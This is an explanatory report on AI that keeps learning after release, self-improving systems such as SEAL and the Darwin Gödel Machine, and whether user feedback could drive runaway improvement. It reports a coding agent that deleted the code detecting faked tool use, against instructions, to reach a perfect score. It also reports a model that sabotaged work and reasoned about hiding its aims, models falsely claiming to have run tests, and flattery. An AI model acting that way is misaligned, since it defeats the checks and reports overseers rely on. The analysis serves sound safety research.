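People can also cause such damage on purpose. Qi and colleagues found, as did *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), that a small amount of malicious training data or experience can make later behaviour much less safe. Some evaluators have begun to look for unintended damage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes tests for misevolution through memory and tools.

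A ban on changing weights would have prevented the damage to the Absolute-Zero models and SEAgent, but it would not have affected the coding agent's saved strategies or the refunds.

### No experiment here shows a stable new goal

None of these experiments shows that a model acquired a stable new goal by learning after deployment. The models trained on harmless examples had mostly stopped refusing, and a few corrections reversed the change. The agents with memories behaved differently because of text in their context, and the effect disappeared in the control without that text. GPT-4o trained on insecure code came closer to showing a new goal because its misbehaviour spread across subjects, but about four in five of its answers to the selected questions were normal.

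Anthropic's reward-hacking model is the strongest candidate for a model with a goal of its own. It sabotaged work and reasoned about hiding its aims, as one would expect from such a model. But it did so inconsistently, and a model can also produce such reasoning by imitating stories about deceptive AI. To settle the matter, researchers would have to identify a specific aim, use it to predict what the model would do in new situations, and check that the aim survived further training. Even a clear result would show only that such training can produce a goal, not that everyday use does, because the model learned in a laboratory before any release.

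### Three ways that learning in use might change values

Some of the reasons to expect more serious changes in future come from argument rather than experiment. The forum essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a series on language-model agents that keep learning, describes three ways an agent's values might change after release.

A developer loses control over how an agent generalises if the agent keeps learning after release. Before release, the developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever work it receives. The essay treats this as further training with a new objective, to do well at the job. It compares the agent to people whose jobs change them. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about time, and a salesperson may become more manipulative.

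Experiments support the idea that further training can change a model's goals and refusals, though the comparison with people adds little to that evidence. Training on harmless data erodes refusals, reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, and Absolute-Zero models became less safe while setting their own training tasks. How far these changes would go over months in a real workplace is still conjecture.

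The essay's main reply is character training, which teaches a model the personality and values its developer wants. A developer could repeat it throughout deployment, for example by adding a short session before each day's release in a cycle like Cursor's. Guo and colleagues' ten examples suggest that this could work for refusals. But the safety training that Shao and colleagues tried gave only a partial recovery, and the misconduct in agent tasks persisted after Anthropic's chat training. Repeated training would probably have to cover the kinds of work the agent does as well as conversation.

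An agent that thinks about its goals might replace many specific values with a simpler and broader one. The AI researcher Richard Ngo calls this value systematisation, and gives the example of a person who starts with common moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, someone who cares primarily about maximising welfare. The result can be admirable, such as greater concern for animals, or terrible, such as a wish to end all suffering by ending all life.

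The essay lists several things that might prompt such reflection. An agent told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where it can't be both. An agent may also face decisions on which people have no settled preferences. A change in its beliefs might undermine one of its values, as when an agent that cares about conscious beings decides that consciousness doesn't exist. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them. An agent that keeps learning could store its conclusions and act on them later.

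This route is conjecture, because the essay supports it with the example of human philosophers and with reasoning about what would be useful to an agent, not with an experiment in which a model's values changed this way. A sceptic can reply that an agent may think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay answers that planning sometimes requires an agent to question its subgoals, so it will develop a habit of questioning goals. It concedes that this habit may not extend to the agent's highest aims and that several other researchers disagree. Strong character training might also keep reflection within acceptable limits.

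A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and if they share a memory store or weight updates, a value that one copy acquires can reach the others. Alex Mallen, whose argument the essay adopts, thinks the values most likely to spread are those concerned with long-term influence, because a copy that holds them has a reason to pass them on. He considers most such values dangerous. The essay adds that an agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general aim through reflection, and then pass the aim to other copies.

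The evidence that a new value can spread between AIs is indirect. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post "seed prompts" online, which help other people call up the same persona, but this kind of spread depends on people to carry the text. Coding agents on the same project already share instruction files, so a direct channel exists, although the essay gives no case of a new value spreading through one. With central weight updates, a value could spread without any AI having a motive to spread it. The taste for goblins in OpenAI's models isn't a goal, but it shows how persistent a habit can be when one model's answers help to train the next.

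### Keeping updates bounded and readable

According to the essay, all of these risks are much worse when updates are hard to interpret and no bound limits drift. The essay therefore favours drift bounds and agents that store what they learn as text. A monitor could read the text for signs of a changed goal, filter out bad lessons before the agent stores them, and delete memories once the agent's behaviour has drifted too far.

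Updates stored as readable text have their own weaknesses. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, each memory was harmless plain text, so a monitor that checked entries separately would have approved them all. The harm appeared only when the agent used the memories in a dangerous situation, so someone has to test the agent with its memories as well as read them. Text is also easy to copy, so if everything an agent has learned is in a few files, another agent could reproduce that learning without stealing any weights.

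Limits might also reduce ability too much. Steven Byrnes, another researcher quoted in the essay, doubts that language models could ever invent new fields of knowledge by themselves, but argues that if they could, they would need to keep changing their weights. According to the essay, text may be enough for most office work, and companies will probably keep any unbounded agents mostly in-house and release tested snapshots, unless competitors or open-source projects push them not to. If that forecast is right, a rule that applies only to public products would miss the agents that change most.

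Learning after release could also improve safety by letting a developer correct a fault soon after seeing it. With a frozen model, the usual quick remedy is to edit the system prompt, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o flattered its users. Retraining the model on the cases it got wrong might fix the problem more thoroughly. The authors caution that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach values equally well. For refusals, at least, the ten examples used by Guo and colleagues suggest that a correction can be quick and require little data. A complete ban on changing weights after release would also rule out such corrections.

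## Two systems that train or rewrite themselves: SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine

People who want to ban self-improving AI fear a system whose changes to itself make it better at improving itself. Two research projects from 2025 came closer to this than any product that learns from its users. SEAL, from MIT, is a language model that writes its own training data and trains on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program but does not change its underlying language model. Both ran for more than one round, so they provide some evidence on whether early gains make later ones larger.

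### How SEAL writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) compares a model using its method, SEAL, to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. A model learns surprisingly little from training directly on a passage of text. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was asked questions about a passage without being shown it, and answered 32.7% correctly before training on the passage and 33.5% afterwards. SEAL therefore has the model turn the passage into better training material, called a self-edit.

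The inner loop updates the model on one self-edit:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, including inferences and restatements.
2. Software fine-tunes the model on this list, using LoRA to keep the update small.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop teaches the model to write more useful lists. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five lists, and software runs the inner loop three times on each list. The software then picks the list that led to the best average score for each passage. The inner loop fine-tunes the model's weights $\theta$ on the self-edit $SE$ to produce temporary weights $\theta'$, and the reward is the accuracy of $\theta'$ on the questions $\tau$. The software then returns to $\theta$ and fine-tunes it to write lists like the winning ones. The model therefore carries mainly a skill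 at writing lists into the next round, since the software discards the updates that taught it each passage.

After two rounds, the model answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.7% when it trained on lists it wrote before the outer loop and 46.3% with lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. SEAL also scored highest when the researchers trained on 200 passages at once, with 43.8% against 41.0% for the model's earlier lists and 39.4% for GPT-4.1's. But they had chosen passages that the original model could already understand when it had the text in its context. The training improved the model's recall of the passages, which a frozen model wouldn't have needed if given the same text.

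A second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles that each require working out a rule from a few examples. The self-edit chooses from a list of ways to transform the examples, such as rotating them, and sets how fast and how long to train. A model with 1 billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles without a weight update. It succeeded in 20% of attempts with self-edits it had not learned to choose, and in 72.5% after one round of the outer loop. The test had only eight puzzles with five attempts each, so 72.5% is 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings people had found, so SEAL was learning to get closer to those settings, which scored 100%.

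### SEAL's gains mostly shrank

Zweiger and colleagues repeated the passage experiment with five different instructions for writing the training material. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly and the gain in percentage points from each round.

| Instruction | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
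| Write a long list | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 3.1 | −0.6 |
| Write a very long list | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Rewrite the passage | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| Write questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The second gain was smaller than the first in four of the five cases. In the fifth it was 0.4 points larger, or about four of the 974 test questions. Further rounds with the standard instruction brought diminishing returns, which Zweiger and colleagues attribute to the model quickly settling on a style of short, easily learned facts. Part of what the model learned may have been to write more. When asked for a long list, it scored 49.3% without any outer loop, higher than it scored after two rounds of training with the standard instruction.

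SEAL is also slow because it has to fine-tune and test a model to evaluate each self-edit. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round consists of 750 trials and took about six hours on two high-end processors.

A model that learns in use needs to keep what it learned, and SEAL does this poorly. When the researchers updated it on eight passages in a row, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined but never collapsed. *STABLE* (2025) attributes this forgetting to the lack of a gate, and adds one that tests each edit before accepting it, scaling it down or rejecting it. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) lets the model choose which of its layers to update, and measures both how well it learns new passages and how well it retains earlier ones. Zweiger told MIT News that fully deployed self-adapting models were "still far off".

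SEAL's recursion is also limited. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that improves the software around the model. But in practice, SEAL can only choose training data and settings. People wrote the procedure that turns these into new weights, and the model can't change it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own program

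Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical idea from 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. According to *Goedel Machines*, it can even change its goal, but only if it proves that the change is useful by the standard of its present goal. That would be a strong protection against goal drift, but nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proofs with tests, which are feasible but guarantee much less.

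A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a scaffold, that gives the model its instructions and tools and organises its work. The initial agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each of 80 iterations then added a new agent:

1. Software selects a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
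3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code it joins the archive, and the better agents go on to longer tests.

The archive keeps weak agents as well as strong ones. If an agent has solved a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

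$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves half its tasks but already has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05, almost the same as the 0.047 given to an agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children. The search therefore keeps returning to agents with few children, in case a change that lowers the score at first makes a higher score possible later. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

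### What the agent gained, and how much came from recursion

The best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real faults in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agent had scored higher, 38.0%, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search. The initial agent scored about the same on both sets, so the best agent's higher score on those 50 tasks probably comes from selecting the best of many agents on a small test.

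The changes behind these gains were ordinary engineering, such as a tool that replaces a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. OpenHands, an open-source agent that people designed around the same Claude model, scored 51.0% on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched that score in two weeks, at a cost of about $22,000.

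Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. Polyglot scores here are for the 50 tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Initial agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive keeps only the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

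Recursion helps only if an improved agent is better at making the next improvement. When the initial agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain didn't require recursion. The other 11 points are evidence that recursion helped. Gains also tapered off sooner when the initial agent made all the changes, and only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. But the full run cost more than twice as much, and the researchers report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

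This doesn't mean that each gain made the next one larger. Improved agents may be better at modifying themselves, while useful modifications become harder to find. Zhang and colleagues describe continued progress over the 80 iterations but leave open whether a longer run would keep improving.

### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate run, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its context was very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and that the test had passed, when it had not used any tool. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program insert markers into the record whenever the model used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating tool use. The highest score, 2.0, required real tool use every time the program called the model and no detected imitation.

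One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, because it had deleted the code that inserted the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model's fault remained, but the check could no longer detect it. A comment in the new code describes the deletion as a switch to a structured format, so we can't tell from the record whether anything in the system represented it as cheating. It is still a clear case of reward hacking, and it required no change to the model's weights. Hiding the checking code made such hacks less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

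The main experiments had a similar weakness. The prompt that asked o1 to propose improvements included the benchmark's private tests, so an agent could have stored the answers in its code. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the logs and modifications. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the initial agent's score, and stored SWE-bench answers wouldn't explain that gain.

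### Automatic tests and user reactions as measures of success

Both systems relied on answers that people had prepared. SEAL used questions with reference answers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine used programming tasks with tests that software could run. Such tests have two advantages over the user reactions used to train Composer and used in the flattering GPT-4o update. Software can give two versions of a system the same task as often as necessary, and a program that returns the wrong number fails however the agent describes it.

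Someone has to pay for the trials and write the tests. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, although running 60 Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost only $5. A company that already serves millions of users gets their reactions almost for free, including for work that nobody has written a test for, such as giving advice or writing a letter.

Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that SEAL can't train on text without accompanying questions. They suggest that the model could write the questions itself while the passage is still in its context. This would provide plenty of questions, but a model that misreads a passage might write both false training data and questions that reward it. Zweiger and colleagues make a related objection to other methods, arguing that a model that supplies its own rewards is limited by its ability to judge.

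Automatic tests are therefore a better signal of growth in ability than user reactions, but only where someone can specify a correct result and protect the test from the system being tested. User reactions are available for more kinds of tasks, but they are weaker evidence that the work was correct.

### Where the curves stood in late 2026

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are as a group. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that the machine's designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a perfect measure of this productivity would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate it from the descendants tested so far.

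In the original system, people wrote the step that decides what to improve, and it stayed fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agent edit that step too. Some hyperagents added a persistent memory and a way of tracking their own performance. The new system's results on Polyglot were comparable to the original's. It also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and what it learned there about making improvements carried over to grading mathematics. This is stronger evidence of recursion than the 2025 experiment, because nearly all the benefit on the new task came from the part of the agent that makes improvements. But people still fixed the tasks and the evaluation method, and the models stayed frozen. In the November 2026 version, the researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

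*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Earlier systems based each change on one failed attempt, whereas this one can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. By changing only the scaffold, it raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The newer system started with a stronger model, and people devised its better search method, so the rise from 30.7% in 2025 to 93.3% in 2026 does not show that self-improvement is speeding up. The benchmark also has little room left to measure progress, since the Qwen agent could gain at most another 6.7 points.

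Liu and colleagues also analyse a simplified mathematical model, which suggests another reason for caution about such curves. It treats an agent as a list of $L$ features, of which $d$ are wrong. Each task depends on $k$ features chosen at random, and the agent succeeds only if all of them are right, with probability

$$P = \left(\frac{L-d}{L}\right)^k.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 features and each task depends on five. If ten features are wrong, fixing one raises the success rate from 3.1% to 5.0%. If only one is wrong, fixing it raises the rate from 77.4% to 100%. Both repairs are the same size, but the second adds more than ten times as many percentage points and leaves nothing to improve. A score can therefore rise faster and faster as the system approaches a fixed limit. To show runaway improvement, researchers would have to account for the effort behind each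 gain.

### What a ban on weight updates would miss

A ban on changing weights after release would stop a product from using SEAL, whose main achievement so far is helping a language model retain more of the text it is given. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled an agent's scores on programming tasks, but the ban would still allow its method, because it rewrites the agent's code and leaves the language model unchanged.

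The new ability can also transfer to another model without any training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that their system had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the initial scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one. A safety assessment that used the initial scaffold would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do. The effect is hard to predict, though. On Polyglot, the scaffold evolved for that benchmark raised both Claude models' scores by little more than one point.

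These changes took place in isolated test environments, but a product could make them while people use it. Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey of self-improving agents, modifies its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a software problem. Even if its weights stay the same, it may finish the job with tools that no evaluator has seen.

Lawmakers could cover such systems with a broader definition. Pacchiardi and colleagues define an AI system's parameters to include both the weights and the connections between its models. A rule based on that definition would probably cover an agent that adds a second model to check its work, but might not cover one that writes itself a better editing tool. ControlAI's condition against AIs improving AIs would cover both, because a language model proposes and writes each change.

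## Whether learning from millions of users could cause runaway improvement

SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine each learned from a small set of laboratory tests. A commercial model that kept learning after release would have far more to learn from, because millions of people would give it work and react to the results. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes the strongest case that this could produce a superintelligence, and his argument doesn't require AI to do any AI research.

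### One model that learns every job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, starts from a weakness of frozen models. When he writes an essay with a chatbot, its suggestions improve after he corrects a few paragraphs, but it loses what it learned about his taste when the session ends. His human editors kept what they learned and became very good. He compares instructing a frozen model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which wouldn't teach anyone to play however good the notes were.

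Suppose developers overcame this weakness, so that an AI could learn a job as well as a person does. Unlike people, copies of a model working in different jobs could have what they learned merged by the developer. One model would then be learning every job in the economy at once. Patel thinks it "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even if researchers made no further progress on algorithms.

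As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 copies of a model each worked 2,000 hours a year, the model would gain about 10,000 years of full-time experience annually, equal to 250 careers of 40 years.

The copies might not have to learn efficiently. A reader who replied to Patel's second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, suggests that AI agents could need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still master a job sooner, because tens of thousands of copies could collect it. 10,000 copies would collect it in a tenth of the time a person needs. The reader makes an exception for skills like winning a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars. The same difficulty would arise with any task that is rare or takes years to show a result.

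Patel's December essay also describes one way the merging might work, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central "hive mind" model. The developer trains this model on the lessons in batches, a process called distillation. This resembles Cursor's cycle for Composer, but covers all kinds of work instead of only programming. Working in batches would also let the developer test the merged model before sending it out again.

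In November 2025 Patel put the argument to Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Sutskever accepted much of the premise. He imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to become a programmer or a doctor, so deployment would involve a period of trial and error. But when Patel asked whether broad deployment would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever talked about economic growth. He thinks very rapid growth is possible but won't predict how rapid, because efficient AI workers would speed it up while the size of the world would slow it down. This is a weaker claim than Patel's, because an economy could grow very fast from many copies of one skilled AI worker, even if the copies never became more skilled.

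### Whether a language model could keep learning

Steven Byrnes doubts that language models could invent new fields of knowledge by themselves, but he sets a very high standard. In a passage quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, he compares such open-ended learning to how humanity, between 30,000 BC and today, invented new fields and then built further fields on them. The AI would have to do this without any human input. He thinks it would need weight updates because language models already struggle with large bodies of interrelated ideas unlike anything in their original training, and holding centuries of new knowledge only in the context window would be an extreme case of that problem.

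Learning from users is easier, because users provide human input all the time. A model could learn a thousand existing trades without inventing a new one, so Patel's argument could hold even if Byrnes is right. But Byrnes's objection suggests that the growth would stop once the model had learned what people could teach it, unless it could come up with new ideas itself.

The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Updating a model's weights during use tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, or there is too little useful data for more than very small updates. The post's author is fairly confident of this but hasn't reviewed the research thoroughly. If the post is right, a company could pool its agents' lessons in a shared library of text even if changing weights were banned.

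Patel is less optimistic about text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses a long session into a summary. He found that it often undid improvements he had made with it because the summary left out the reasons for them. He expects such summaries to work even worse outside software engineering, where less of the relevant knowledge is written down.

In June 2025 Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that people at Anthropic were more hopeful. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and the researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By late November of that year, no confirmed example of such a solution had appeared.

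### When gains compound

A simple model shows what runaway improvement would require. Let the first round of learning add $g$ points to a model's ability, and let each later gain be $k$ times the one before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$S_n = g + gk + gk^2 + \dots + gk^{n-1} = g\,\frac{1-k^n}{1-k} \qquad (k \neq 1).$$

If $k$ is below 1, the total gain approaches $g/(1-k)$ and never passes it. With a first gain $g$ of 2 points and $k = 0.8$, this limit is $2/0.2 = 10$ points. With $k = 1.1$, the total grows without limit. The table gives the total gain in points, on a scale with no maximum score.

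| Rounds | $k = 0.8$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 10 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 20 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 40 | 114.5 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 100 | 2,327.8 |

After five rounds, the totals are close enough that measurement error could hide the difference, but after fifty they are far apart. For comparison, SEAL's standard instruction produced a second gain about 0.8 times as large as the first.

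In practice $k$ would change from round to round. Suppose it starts at 1.3 and falls by 0.1 each round. The first four gains are 2, 2.6, 3.1 and 3.4 points, which look like the start of runaway growth. But the gains then stop growing and shrink, and the total levels off just below 24 points. Sustained growth would require $k$ to stay at 1 or above.

Progress can also speed up if each improved model completes the next round faster, even when every gain is the same size. Learning from users limits this speedup, because people need time to read an answer, run the code or discover that the advice was bad. Cursor's cycle took about five hours, and much of the most valuable feedback would take longer to arrive.

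*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. It defines a feedback loop as any arrangement in which a system's outputs later become its inputs. Most technologies arguably have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. The paper reserves "self-sustaining acceleration" for when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Whether this happens depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

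Suppose a model that is 1% more capable gets lessons from its users that are 0.5% more useful, and lessons that are 1% more useful make the next model 0.6% more capable. A 1% gain in capability then leads to a further gain of 0.3%, since $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. That gain leads to another of 0.09%, and so on, so the loop adds only about 0.43% to the original 1%. The product of the two elasticities, 0.5 and 0.6, acts as $k$, which would have to reach 1 for the loop to sustain growth.

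By the paper's standard, a product that improves only because it keeps attracting new users is not accelerating by itself. Its improvement depends on a growing supply of human labour, even if the users don't think of their clicks and corrections as work.

### What users can contribute

More users provide more lessons, but many will be duplicates. In his December essay, Patel gives the example of AI consultants. The first 1,000 copies would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He would not be surprised if the benefit followed a power law, in which each doubling of the benefit requires multiplying the number of copies by the same factor.

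Suppose ten times as many copies halve the number of mistakes. Starting from 1,000 copies, the first halving takes 9,000 more copies, the second takes another 90,000, and the third another 900,000. A product with 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT had in April 2025, could multiply its users by ten only once, because a second tenfold increase would exceed the world's population. Each person could employ many agents, but those agents would still do the kinds of work that people needed.

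The gains from each additional example might shrink more slowly in some occupations. After a million tax returns, the next one probably resembles an earlier one, but after a million scientific experiments, the next may still produce a result nobody has seen. Research is therefore the most promising source of sustained gains, although it involves fewer people than most office work.

A better product can also attract more users, whose data make it better still. Patel is sceptical that this gives any company a runaway advantage, because earlier supposed "flywheels", including user engagement with chatbots, did little to reduce competition between AI companies. This is good evidence about whether one company can pull ahead, but weaker evidence about how fast AI improves overall, since several companies could speed up together if they kept copying one another.

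Users' ability to judge the model's work is a more serious limit. When a programming assistant is poor, almost any user can see that its code doesn't run. As it improves, the remaining faults become harder to spot, and eventually it may write code that its users can't evaluate. Training on their reactions then teaches it to write code that seems right to them, much as training on user ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering. So $k$ would probably fall as the model approached the ability of the people judging it.

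Some work can be judged by its outcome regardless of the user's expertise, such as whether a bridge stands or a drug trial succeeds. But these outcomes can be slow and expensive to obtain, and a model may not be able to identify which of its many decisions caused a failure.

Sutskever suggests a way around this limit. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without a teacher scoring every action, because the teenager has an immediate sense of how well the drive is going. Researchers call this internal estimate a value function. If an AI had one as reliable as a person's, it could learn from work that its users couldn't judge. Sutskever believes this is possible but would not discuss how. The teenager's example shows that such learning can exist, but without a method that outsiders can examine, it doesn't show that language models are close to it.

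Most user corrections contain knowledge that at least one person already has. A model that learned from all of them might have more knowledge than any human, but its progress would slow as it ran out of existing knowledge to learn. To keep improving at the same rate, it would need discoveries, made either by people or by the model itself.

Much of what a deployed model still has to learn will be local knowledge. Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that they could easily train a model for that. Patel objected that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks. An AI that learned on the job could acquire this knowledge without a special training programme, but knowing how one laboratory prepares its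 slides is of little use in a bank or a different laboratory. Customers may also forbid a developer to share with their competitors what its model learned while working for them.

Gains compound only if learning one task makes the model better at learning the next. Knowing more tax law makes an accountant better at tax, but not much better at learning chemistry. Hyperagents transferred a method of improvement to grading mathematics, but people had set its tasks and tests. Patel also observes that AI companies pay experts to help teach models individual skills, such as using Excel, which would be unnecessary if present models generalised from experience as people do.

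These limits make it more likely that $k$ is below 1 when a model learns from today's users. Nobody has measured $k$, and Cursor's small published gains don't show whether it is below 1. This reasoning would not apply to a model that could reliably judge its own work and use each job to improve how it learns.

### A dangerous jump without runaway growth

A system can become dangerous even when $k$ is well below 1. If the first gain is 20 points and $k = 0.5$, the total never exceeds 40 points, but half of that arrives in the first round, perhaps before anyone has strengthened the safeguards. If the first gain is 0.01 points and $k = 1.1$, the growth is technically runaway, but twenty rounds add less than 0.6 points, so a developer who measured it regularly would have plenty of time to respond.

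Pooling what copies of a model learn creates another danger. One copy might learn how a laboratory grows bacteria, a second how customs officers inspect parcels, and a third how suppliers check their customers. None of these lessons would be alarming on its own, but together they could help somebody obtain and ship a dangerous organism. This could happen even if each copy had improved only slightly and no further improvement followed. Tests of individual copies could miss the danger, so a tester would have to examine the merged model.

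Patel himself doesn't expect runaway gains for the first company that succeeds at continual learning. He thinks that company might win outright if a complete solution appeared suddenly, but he expects progress to be gradual, as it was with learning from examples in the context window. GPT-3 demonstrated that ability in 2020, and developers were still improving it years later. In December 2025 Patel predicted that a company would release a partial version of continual learning within about a year, that rivals would soon copy it, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

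In his June essay he concludes from this that people will have plenty of warning, but that depends on companies releasing the early versions. According to the essay that quotes Byrnes, companies may keep their least restricted agents largely in-house but release tested snapshots fairly often, in which case the public would still get some warning, though later than the companies. Sutskever now puts more weight on gradual release because, he says, people find it very hard to imagine powerful AI and will respond to it properly only when they can see it.

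### The route through AI research

An AI that helped to design its successor inside a laboratory would avoid several of these limits. It would be working directly on AI design, the ability that matters for the next round, so its gains wouldn't have to transfer from accountancy or customer service. Researchers can test the results automatically, without waiting for customers or collecting data from users. In his interview with Sutskever, Patel presented this as a separate possibility from learning through broad deployment.

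The evidence for such a loop is stronger than the evidence for runaway learning from users, but still incomplete. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports figures that Anthropic published in June 2026. Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years before. Anthropic said that AI could not yet design and build its own successors with little human help, and that it would not inevitably reach that point.

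More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Engineers might use the extra code for tools they would previously have done without, while the difficult decisions about what to try next take as long as before. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that the figures are evidence that the technology is helpful, but not that it is a great leap. Critics also note that a company about to sell shares to the public has a commercial reason to make its technology sound powerful.

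PostTrainBench comes closer to measuring research itself, because it tests whether AI agents can train other language models. According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*, the score rose from 9.9% with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 in roughly six months. This is a large increase in a skill that a self-improving system would need. But people led the development of both models, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from AI. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled is more relevant, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

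Even that estimate doesn't show that AI progress would accelerate by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats this as a separate question from whether AI could do all the research, though it notes that some people have assumed the one would lead to the other. Automated researchers would still need computers for their experiments, and good ideas might become harder to find. A clear test would hold human labour and computing power constant and see whether progress continued to accelerate. No such test exists, and both inputs have been growing quickly. In June 2025 Patel said the computing power used to train leading systems was growing more than fourfold a year, a rate he didn't think could last beyond the decade.

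Patel also finds it implausible that automated researchers will invent human-like learning. They would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, while lacking a child's ability to learn. The reader who replied to his December essay thinks they wouldn't need that ability, and would only have to speed up the usual process of writing code, running experiments and analysing results. The reader suggests that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, and AI automates nearly all programming within a few years, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work could take one to three.

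If the reader is right, the laboratory route could lead to the kind of learning that Patel's argument depends on. A ban on learning from users would then not stop the research that made such learning possible, and might take effect only after the system had become very capable.

### Whether a capable AI would avoid improving itself

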